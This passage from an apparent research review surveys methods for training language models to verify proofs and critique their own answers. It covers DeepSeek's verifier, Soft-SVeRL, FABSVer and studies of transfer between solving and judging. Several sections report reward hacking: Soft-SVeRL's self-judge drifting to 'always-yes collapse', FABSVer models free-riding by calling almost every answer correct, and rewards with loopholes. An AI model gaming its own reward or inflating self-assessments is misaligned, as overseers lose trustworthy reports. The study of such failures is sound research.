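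*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) found that newer models also reach the right verdict for wrong reasons. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs, and a grading model compared the annotations with critiques by 11 models. Each model's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. When the models' reasons also had to be right, the average score fell by 9 points, and GPT-5.5's score at its highest reasoning setting fell from 76.0 to 64.9. Many models were also too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. The researchers picked proofs on which a verifier's repeated judgments disagreed, so models probably do better on ordinary proofs.

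Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier with a reward based on comparing its critique with an expert's. Missing a fault therefore lowers the reward, which it does not do under DeepSeek's rules for the meta-verifier. The method needs an expert annotation for each flawed proof, and they collected about 2,000 annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the verifier to reject too many proofs, so they added about 1,200 that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The finished system judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if every verdict is favorable. It scored 82.1 on verdicts alone, well above GPT-5.5, but the repeated judging may explain part of that lead.

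### Teaching the author of a proof to judge it

DeepSeek's next step was to train a model that could write proofs and criticize them in the same response. Without this training, the model tended to call its own proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward for a correctly formatted response was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the grade for its self-critique.

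Suppose the self-critique always gets full marks for its reasons. A perfect proof that the model rates as perfect then earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.62 with an accurate rating and 0.50 if the model rates it as perfect. Rating a flawed proof accurately always increases the total, but repairing the proof increases it more, from 0.62 to 1 in the last case. The model's rating earns credit only for agreeing with a separate verifier.

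The model could use its self-critique to revise a proof over several attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 independent runs per problem and up to eight attempts per run. The average score of the final proofs rose with the number of attempts allowed. The proofs the model scored highest were also much better than average. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded these proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with a similar verifier. The same verifier graded the proofs for a set of 91 problems on which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without revision. If the verifier overlooks a certain kind of error, training could make that error more common, and these scores would not show it.

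The competition results carry more weight because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. The model did better than Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half.

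These results required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and judged each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques, favoring those that had found faults, and wrote a revision for every pair. This continued until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The expert grades support the model's verdicts, because the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed every check, and the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs for the others. The grades don't show how much the self-critique reward added, since there was no comparison with a model trained without it.

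Repeated checking also reduced the need for experts during training. To label a new proof, the system collected many critiques and had the meta-verifier vote on the faults they reported. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score passed this vote, the proof received that score. If no critique reported a valid fault, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgments.

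### Learning from a version of the model that has the solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, wanted to train good critiques without human grades or a stronger model. Their method relies on the fact that finding a flaw is easier with a correct solution at hand, because the model can compare the two. They therefore use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, a flawed attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training moves the student's critiques toward the teacher's by minimizing

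$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\left(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^{*}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^{*})\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $y^{*}$ the reference solution. $V_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities for each possible verdict and critique, $V^{*}$ gives the teacher's, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary reinforcement learning for correct verdicts. The comparison is on-policy, meaning that the student writes its own critique and training moves its probabilities throughout that critique toward the teacher's. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

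The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier. The researchers chose problems that the model solved in less than 20% of 32 attempts (Hard) or never solved (Hardest). Each group had about 150 mathematics test problems. The solver could revise its answer up to 20 times, and stopped when the verifier accepted it. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| | Math, Hardest | Math, Hard | Science, Hardest | Science, Hard |
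|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

On mathematics, final accuracy was up to twice as high with the trained verifier as with the untrained one. The trained verifier also beat Qwen3-32B, but that comparison favored it because the larger model made only one attempt. Wu and Raghunathan made a fairer comparison by having the trained verifier choose among independent answers from the 8B model, with as many answers as there were attempts in the revision loop. Revision still did better, so the benefit of the critiques went beyond selecting among answers.

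The science questions came from SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The untrained verifier was practically useless on them, while the trained one raised accuracy on the Hardest questions from 1.5% to 21.0%. Some of this gain may come from subject knowledge, because the teacher's critiques drew on reference solutions, and the student could have learned facts from those critiques as well as a better way of checking.

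Three other ways of training the verifier helped little or not at all on the mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct verdicts gave a small improvement, while supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques gave none. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning trains the student to imitate finished critiques, but when it writes its own and departs from the teacher's wording, it soon produces sentences unlike any in its training examples. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier, as DeepSeek had done, also had little effect.

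### Better verdicts or better explanations

A trained verifier could help because it stops the loop at the right time or because its explanations are more useful. To separate the two effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the explanation. In the baseline, the solver received only a message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Critiques from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 points over this baseline, and critiques from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points.

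When it used its own verdicts, the trained verifier beat the untrained one by 6.8 points on the same problems. If the effects of better explanations and better verdicts add up, each accounts for about half of that gain. The trained verifier's verdicts were better: when both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

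In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The solver assumed that the sequence approaches the plain average of the starting numbers and answered 1,010. The right answer is 1,347, because the later starting numbers enter more of the averages and so carry more weight. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption, though it didn't explain how to weight the numbers.

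The trained verifier can still reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. In a problem about a watch that loses time, it correctly rejected the solver's answer. But it criticized the solver for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then in the next sentence gave 140 hours as the correct value.

### Why the substitute meta-verifier helped so little

DeepSeek's meta-verifier seemed to improve critiques, but the one in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment had almost no effect. Wu and Raghunathan didn't have access to DeepSeek's model, so they used GPT-5.2 instead. DeepSeek had trained its meta-verifier on mathematicians' grades, so GPT-5.2 may simply have been a worse judge of critiques.

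The two experiments also measured different outcomes. DeepSeek reported that the meta-verifier gave critiques higher grades and that score accuracy stayed the same. It did not report whether proofs improved more after revision. Wu and Raghunathan measured the accuracy of revised answers. Both results could be correct, because a meta-verifier could remove invented faults from critiques without making the solver more successful.

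The most likely explanation, which neither experiment tests directly, is that grades can only reinforce critiques the verifier already writes. If an 8-billion-parameter model never finds the flaw in a hard solution, it produces no good critique for the grades to reinforce. DeepSeek started from a much larger model, which probably wrote good critiques often enough for grading to help. Wu and Raghunathan's teacher can show the student a better critique even when the student would never have written one. The type of mistake may also matter, since DeepSeek's rules mainly penalize invented faults, whereas an untrained Qwen3-8B often accepts wrong solutions without finding any fault.

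### When the model supplies its own reward

All these methods take the reward from something other than the current model's opinion of its own work. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the same network writes the answer, judges it and learns from that judgment. The task was to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model turned each instruction into a checklist in advance. The judge answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was based on the share of yes answers.

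The model's score on IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a model followed instructions, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a separate 120-billion-parameter one. When the model judged itself and both roles were trained together, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps.

The quantity that training maximizes shows how this can happen:

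$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\rho_\theta(x, y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ writes the answer $y$ to the instruction $x$, and $\rho_\theta$ is the reward from the judge. Both depend on the same parameters $\theta$, so training can increase the average reward by making the answers better or by making the judge more lenient, and nothing in the formula favors better answers. Once nearly every answer gets a yes, the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". They add that the judge starts with the same blind spots as the model writing the answers, so it is least reliable on the answers that the model tends to write.

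In another experiment, which helps separate these two causes, they kept the original model fixed as the judge while a copy learned to write answers. After 200 steps, the copy scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. So a weak judge with the same blind spots as the copy gave no useful guidance but did no measurable harm. The damage seems to require a judge that changes along with the model writing the answers, although the model that collapsed trained for twice as long.

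The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also practices judging on examples with known labels, so that its standard doesn't depend only on its own answers. Some of its recent answers are added to these examples, but only if at least 75% of the repeated votes are yes, for a positive label, or at most 37.5% are, for a negative one. When an answer fails the checklist as a whole, a penalty makes the model less likely to vote yes on any item that received at least one yes vote.

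The penalty has to be small. With three votes per item and labeled examples, the model scored 74.8% with a strong penalty and 75.6% with a weaker one. Adding the model's recent answers raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. The final score is 3 points above the starting score, compared with gains of 10 to 11 points from separate judges. The stabilized runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would still work after 400 steps. The remedy also needs outside labels, which limits how far the model can be said to teach itself.

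### Solving and judging in one response

An answer key prevents this kind of collapse, because approving a wrong answer no longer earns a reward. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used an answer key to train models to write a solution, an answer and a verdict in a single response. An earlier method, RISE, trained solving and judging as separate tasks, which requires the model to generate more text. FABSVer took 51% to 71% of RISE's training time.

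A correct answer with a correct verdict earns 1, and a correct answer with a wrong verdict earns 0.5. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model admits that it is wrong and nothing otherwise. These values favor optimism. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the verdict "Correct" earns $p$ on average, while "Incorrect" earns

$$0.5p + 0.25(1 - p) = 0.25 + 0.25p$$

The verdict "correct" therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third, even if the answer is more likely wrong than right. DeepSeek's formula has less of this bias because an accurate verdict adds as much as 0.24 to the reward whether the proof is good or bad.

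Early in training, the models called almost all their answers correct. Their reward for verdicts still rose because their answers were improving, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The models began to recognize their errors only when their answers began improving more slowly. The accuracy of their verdicts then rose faster than the accuracy of their answers.

The table shows average results, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column is the accuracy a judge would get by calling every answer incorrect, calculated from the share of problems solved.

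| | Problems solved | Correct verdicts | Verdict always "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1.5B | 24.4 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| FABSVer, 1.5B | 26.6 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| RISE, 3B | 33.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| FABSVer, 3B | 33.9 | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| RISE, 7B | 42.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| FABSVer, 7B | 44.1 | 73.7 | 55.9 |

The smallest FABSVer model has the most accurate verdicts, but it beats a strategy of rejecting every answer by only 6.4 points, the narrowest margin among the models. The 7-billion-parameter model beats that strategy by 17.8 points. On AIME 2024, the smallest model solved 4.6% of the problems and gave the right verdict 91.7% of the time, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate, at 95.4%.

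Besides combining the two tasks, FABSVer replaces the reference copy of the model every four passes through the data, which lets the model move further from its starting point. This contributes to its advantage over RISE, since without it verdict accuracy at 3 billion parameters fell from 77.0% to 70.8%, below RISE's 74.3%. The models write out their checks before giving a verdict, but the reward depends only on the answer, the verdict and the format, so it has the same loophole as DeepSeek's first reward.

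## Whether training one skill improves the other

FABSVer trains a model to solve and judge at the same time, so any improvement in the model's verdicts could come from practice at judging or from better solving. Researchers can separate these effects by training each skill in its own copy of a model.

### One copy trained to solve, the other to judge

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy earned a reward only for right answers, and the other only for correctly judging its own answers.

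At each step, the second copy wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labeled them using the answer key. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight solutions were wrong, then picked 128 solutions to different problems, half of them right. The copy judged each solution eight times and was trained only on those judgments, with no reward for solving problems.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems, and the average number of tokens per answer.

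| | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to judge: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

The copies trained to judge solved about as many problems on average as the copies trained to solve, using 24% to 74% fewer tokens. Some individual scores differed widely. At 7 billion parameters, the judging copy did better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

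Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but not the other way around. Their results only partly support each half of this claim.

### What the untrained models could already solve

Showing that practice at judging improves solving requires knowing the untrained models' accuracy, which the main comparison omits. For the smallest model, a separate voting test provides a substitute. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the model's most common sampled answer was right.

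| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.2 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Trained to solve | 54.2 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained to judge | 55.2 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 3.3 |

Training to judge raised accuracy by 2 to 3.4 points on the first three sets, so there probably was some transfer. But training to solve raised it by only 1 to 2 points, which makes it an easy standard to match. (On AIME 2025, 3.3% is one problem.)

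*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from another group, provides the best available untrained baseline for the largest model. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested on MATH-500 with the same sampling settings, solved 78.6% of the problems and used 635 tokens per answer. After 1,000 steps of training, the copy trained to solve problems scored 70.9% with 2,437 tokens per answer, and the copy trained to judge scored 74.7% with 783. The two groups may have used different prompts and grading, so the lower scores don't show that training did harm, but there is no good evidence that learning to judge made the 7-billion-parameter model a better solver.

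Chen and colleagues suggest that the copy trained to judge uses fewer tokens because it checks its work only when something seems wrong. A simpler explanation is that its answers stayed about as long as they were before training, while training to solve made the other copy's answers almost four times as long.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* describes a similar experiment but includes the starting point. It used the base versions of the same three models and 16,000 problems from the same collection. The models first imitated 1,339 critiques by GPT-5 to learn the format, then went through reinforcement learning for verdicts, answers or both. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across five sets.

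| | Before reinforcement learning | Rewards for verdicts | Rewards for answers | Rewards for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |

Learning to judge raised solving accuracy by 6 to 8 points at every model size, which was between a quarter and just under half of the gain from learning to solve. Some of the improvement from learning to judge may have little to do with mathematics. The smallest model started at 14.6% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer, and almost any reinforcement learning could correct that.

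The most likely reason the two studies differ is that Chen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had less to gain from further training on solving problems. Where training on solving worked well, training on judging was a poor substitute for it.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same for code in *Critique-Coder*. The reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote worse programs when training rewarded only their verdicts on solutions than when it rewarded only solving problems. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on critique drifts toward evaluating solutions instead of writing complete ones.

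### What learning to solve does for verdicts

The other half of the claimed asymmetry is that better solvers don't become better judges. Chen and colleagues found that, during training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at solving problems but not at judging its own answers. However, a model's own answers change as it trains, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. The study also includes a fairer test, which uses a fixed set of solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before training and the change in percentage points.

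| | Untrained | Change after training to solve | Change after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | +0.4 | +16.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | −4.6 | +5.9 |
| 7B | 64.5 | +4.4 | +5.0 |

The claim fits the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, however, training the model to solve problems improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to judge solutions, and the two trained copies ended up less than a point apart. With only one model at each size, the 7-billion-parameter result could be the start of a trend or due to chance.

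Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here. In the *VeriThinker* tests, the model that wrote the solutions being judged solved 94% of MATH-500, so a judge could improve its score there just by accepting more answers. Chen and colleagues don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clear loss in judging in a model of the same size. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text. To train judging, they gave it an image, a question and two answers by other models, and rewarded it mostly for choosing the answer that people or a GPT model had preferred. To train solving, they used questions about mathematics, charts and photographs. The table shows average scores on 22 tests of solving (some averages were calculated from the individual results) and on two tests of choosing the better answer.

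| | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Rewards for format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained to judge | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Trained to solve | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Trained on a mixture | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Trained to judge, then to solve | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Trained to solve, then to judge | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training a model to solve problems lowered its judging score by almost five points. When a model had already been trained to judge, training it to solve reduced its judging score from 68.1 to 62.9, undoing most of the earlier gain. By contrast, when a model trained to solve was then trained to judge, it improved on both measures.

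Those tests all use other models' answers. For a model's own answers, the best evidence comes from Wu and Raghunathan, who trained Qwen3-8B to solve hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. The trained model then revised its answers, with either itself or the original model as the verifier. The trained model was a more useful verifier than the original, but Wu and Raghunathan call the improvement marginal. This agrees with the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that reasoning training helps models judge answers from other model families but not their own.

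Training models to solve problems has no consistent effect on how well they judge solutions. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, it changed scores for judging other models' work by −5 to +4 points and did little to improve models' judgments of their own work.

### Judging by solving again

Training a model to judge answers may improve its solving simply because it solves problems while judging. Ma and colleagues found when building S²R that models asked to check an answer usually work the problem out again, even when told not to.

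Suppose a model judges only in this way and accepts an answer if it matches its own. Let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem correctly, and $s$ the chance that a wrong attempt happens to produce the same wrong answer it is judging. When the given answer is right, the verdict is correct with probability $p$. When the given answer is wrong, the verdict is correct unless the model makes the matching mistake. If half of the given answers are right, the share of correct verdicts is

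$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1-p)\,s\right]$$

With $s = 0.2$, raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the share of correct verdicts from 76% to 88%. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore also rewards correct solving, but noisily, because a wrong solution often still leads to a correct rejection. Practice at judging should then improve solving, but less than practice at solving does. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* reports this pattern. If this is the whole explanation, the transfer is not evidence that critique is a general skill that also helps with solving.

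One way to test the explanation is to stop the model from solving the problem in writing. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this, though their aim was to shorten the long reasoning of three models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 340,000 problems with solutions to teach the models to reply with one of two fixed sentences, depending on whether the solution was correct or possibly flawed. The table shows averages for MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

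| | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 → 64.0 | 10,407 → 7,264 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 → 55.5 | 10,928 → 8,265 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2 → 74.3 | 9,554 → 6,327 |

Accuracy rose slightly, although the models had never practiced writing solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, also improved on MATH-500, from 78.6% to 80.2%.

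The researchers repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different labels. The effect was similar when they swapped the two replies or replaced them with "North" and "South", but the reasoning did not get shorter when they assigned the replies at random. The model therefore had to learn some difference between right and wrong solutions, not just to be brief, and the wording of the replies didn't matter.

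Re-solving the problem in writing can't explain these gains, although the network may still do part of the calculation internally before it replies. The gains are also smaller than the 6 to 8 points from judging with written reasoning. This is consistent with re-solving accounting for much of the larger effect, but the models and training methods differ too much to estimate its share by subtracting one gain from the other.

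The vision experiment gives a second kind of evidence. The model practiced judging mostly on descriptions of photographs and questions about them, yet its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.6% to 74.0%. Training with a reward for format alone raised the score only to 70.2%, so learning to reason before answering explains little of the gain. Wang, Li and colleagues think that comparing two answers with an image teaches the model to look at images more carefully. If so, judging practice would improve answers without re-solving, but it may do this by improving perception rather than critique.

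A cleaner control would use a task where a model can check an answer without solving the problem, such as Sudoku or finding values that satisfy a logical formula. If practice at judging completed Sudoku grids made a model better at filling them in, re-solving couldn't explain the improvement. None of these experiments used such a task. Chen and colleagues also did not include a run with randomly assigned verdict rewards, which would show how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning of any kind.

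### Learning from written critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Yue and Chen used supervised fine-tuning on full critiques instead of verdict rewards. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o critique each answer, and it marked about 44% of the answers wrong. They then trained three base models to imitate the critiques and, for comparison, trained other copies to imitate GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. The table shows the average percentage solved across six sets of mathematics problems.

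| | Before training | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Imitating GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on the critiques worked better than training on the answers, even though both came from the same teacher. Length explains little of the difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% with critiques about as short as the answers. The critiques also didn't have to be about the model's own mistakes, since it reached 57.1% with critiques of answers from the web and 55.1% with critiques of its own solutions.

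GPT-4o's critiques often include the correct working, so the student is still being trained to solve problems. The training data also puts a plausible mistake next to its correction, which may be why training on critiques helped more than training on answers. The re-solving explanation applies here too, except that the teacher does the solving.

The size of the gain probably depends on the starting model. All three were base models. An hour of training on eight processors brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 80.2% on MATH, close to the 83.6% of its developers' instruction-tuned version. This quick gain suggests that training mostly brought out ability the model already had. When Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their instruction-tuned vision model on up to 113,000 judgments with explanations by GPT, its average over all tests hardly changed. It was 54.3 before the training and between 53.6 and 54.4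 afterward.

### Using the trained judgment on the model's own work

A model that has learned to judge should also be better at catching errors in its own work. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,545 problems. They used GPT-4.1 to turn solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into unfinished solutions containing mistakes, which the models then had to continue. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the copy trained to solve, which was barely better than the untrained one.

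This is stronger evidence of transfer than the average accuracies, because it includes the untrained model and tests a skill that practice at judging should improve. But the errors were injected, and earlier results from Tsui suggest that models correct injected errors far more easily than their own.

In a related measurement in *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues cut off 50 solutions just before the first "Wait". After their training, the model was much less likely to write "Wait" at that point. When they changed a correct step, such as 3 × 7 = 21, to an incorrect one, 3 × 7 = 27, the probability of "Wait" was about one percentage point higher than before training. The model had mostly learned when a check was unnecessary, and had learned only a little about when one was needed.

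When a model judges its own complete answers, the results depend on how it uses the verdicts. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge added its verdicts to a vote among its answers, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. When the copy trained to solve problems did the same, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.2 points.

The vision model gained more. Wang, Li and colleagues had it write 128 answers to each question, then compare them in pairs until one was left. Averaged over five tests, a single answer was right 54.9% of the time, the most common answer 58.3%, the answer chosen by the untrained model 59.4%, and the answer chosen by the trained model 64.0%. The model had practiced judging only other models' answers, so the skill carried over to its own.

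Critique fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at solving problems but did not make it a dependable critic of its own solutions. Adding self-critique slightly lowered its score on MATH. The model solved 78.8% of the problems when it answered directly with a little randomness, 77.2% when it also critiqued its solution and corrected any errors it found, and 77.9% with a separate critique step and up to eight attempts. On a problem asking how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible with four of each, it once answered 1 and approved that answer, and another time gave the correct answer, 16, and rejected it.

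*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares two copies of a reasoning model, one trained on the model's own critiques and the other on critiques by DeepSeek-R1. Both solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt. After one revision, the first copy reached 33.3% and the second 40.0%. DeepSeek-R1's better critiques thus seem to have helped revision, though the difference is only two problems out of 30. They may also help first answers, because fine-tuning on them gave the highest single-attempt accuracy in a separate comparison of training data.

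### Training on both

If judging practice taught a model only what solving practice already does, adding it to training should help little. Chen and colleagues combined the two in three ways: mixing both rewards in every step, training on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600, and alternating, with a phase of judging after every few steps of solving. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the six sets.

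| | Solving only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating between solving and judging was the best combination at every model size, but it beat solving alone by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. At 3 billion parameters, it was no better than judging alone, which reached 29.5%. The judging phases also require extra computation, and the study doesn't report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

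*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* reports gains of similar size. Rewarding both answers and verdicts raised solving accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points over rewarding answers alone, and verdict accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points over rewarding verdicts alone, so practice at each skill helped the other. This method mixed both rewards in each step, as the least successful combination in the other study did.

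Ruan and colleagues replaced 20% of the programming problems in the training data with judging tasks, keeping the amount of data constant. Qwen3-4B then solved 59.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 56.6% after training only on solving and 54.2% before training. The programs Qwen3-4B judged came from a model that solved fewer of the training problems than it did, so learning from a stronger model can't explain the gain. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep, which may have inflated the scores.

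Training on both solving and judging thus gave a small benefit in mathematics and code, in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The vision model is a partial exception. Mixing the two kinds of data made it worse at solving than training on solving alone, and combining them helped only when the judging practice came after the solving practice.

### Practicing with a critic in the loop

A model can also learn from critiques without being trained to write them. In verifier-in-the-loop training, Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B attempt a problem, then repeatedly revise its answer in response to critiques from their trained verifier. They kept the verifier fixed and trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended only on whether its final answer was right.

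The experiment began with a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After the new training, its first attempts were right more often, even without a verifier. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems the original model had never solved, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on those it had solved less than 20% of the time. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

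Wu and Raghunathan found this surprising, because the solver could have earned its reward by relying on the critiques without improving its first attempts. However, training also put some direct pressure on first attempts, because the loop ended as soon as the verifier accepted an answer, so a correct first answer could earn the reward immediately.

To find out how much the critic mattered, they compared several versions. The table shows average accuracy in percent over both groups of problems.

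| | First attempt | After up to 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Loop with the solver's own critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| No loop, starting from half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| Loop with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The setup in the second row uses no reference solutions, though its reward still requires an answer key. The solver's own critiques produced most of the improvement in first attempts, and the trained verifier added only 1.4 points. The verifier's advantage rose to almost 4 points after revision.

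In the third row, the model trained by continuing from the first half of a correct solution. It received no critiques during training, yet its first attempts improved by 5.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the loop with its own critiques. Both methods make hard problems solvable during training. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it nothing to learn from, but a few revisions or a partial solution can produce some successes. Much of the gain in first attempts may come from these successes rather than from critique itself. Giving the model the same number of fresh attempts in each episode, without feedback, would test this.

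The loop did teach the solver to use critiques. With the same number of attempts, the original Qwen3-8B did better by revising in response to feedback than by writing new solutions and having a verifier choose among them. After training only on first answers, the solver did better by writing new solutions. After training in the loop, revision was again the better method.

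## Whether better solvers are better critics

Researchers can also compare existing models to see whether the best solvers are the best critics and whether each model judges worst on the questions it can't answer. Scores for solving and judging need a common scale, because solving 60% of a set of hard problems is a good result, while judging 60% of answers correctly is only slightly better than random guessing.

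### One scale for answers, verdicts and critiques

Saunders and colleagues measure generation, discrimination (their word for verification) and critique on one scale, the quality of the answer each leads to. The generation score is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one it rates as less likely to contain flaws. For critique, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious fault.

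Suppose a model answers each addition problem twice, with an independent 60% chance of being right each time. Both answers will be right on 36% of the problems and both wrong on 16%, so the choice between them matters only on the other 48%. A perfect judge would reach 84% accuracy. If choosing by the model's verdicts gives the right answer in three quarters of the cases that matter, accuracy is 72%, which is 12 points above that of a single answer. If choosing by its critiques does so in 60% of those cases, accuracy is 64.8%, a gain of 4.8 points. The 7.2-point difference would suggest that the model's verdicts depend on information missing from its critiques.

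Both answers are to the same problem, so telling hard problems from easy ones doesn't improve a model's score. Saunders and colleagues also trained each of their five models on all three tasks together, so that information about a fault that a model can use when answering should also be available when it critiques.

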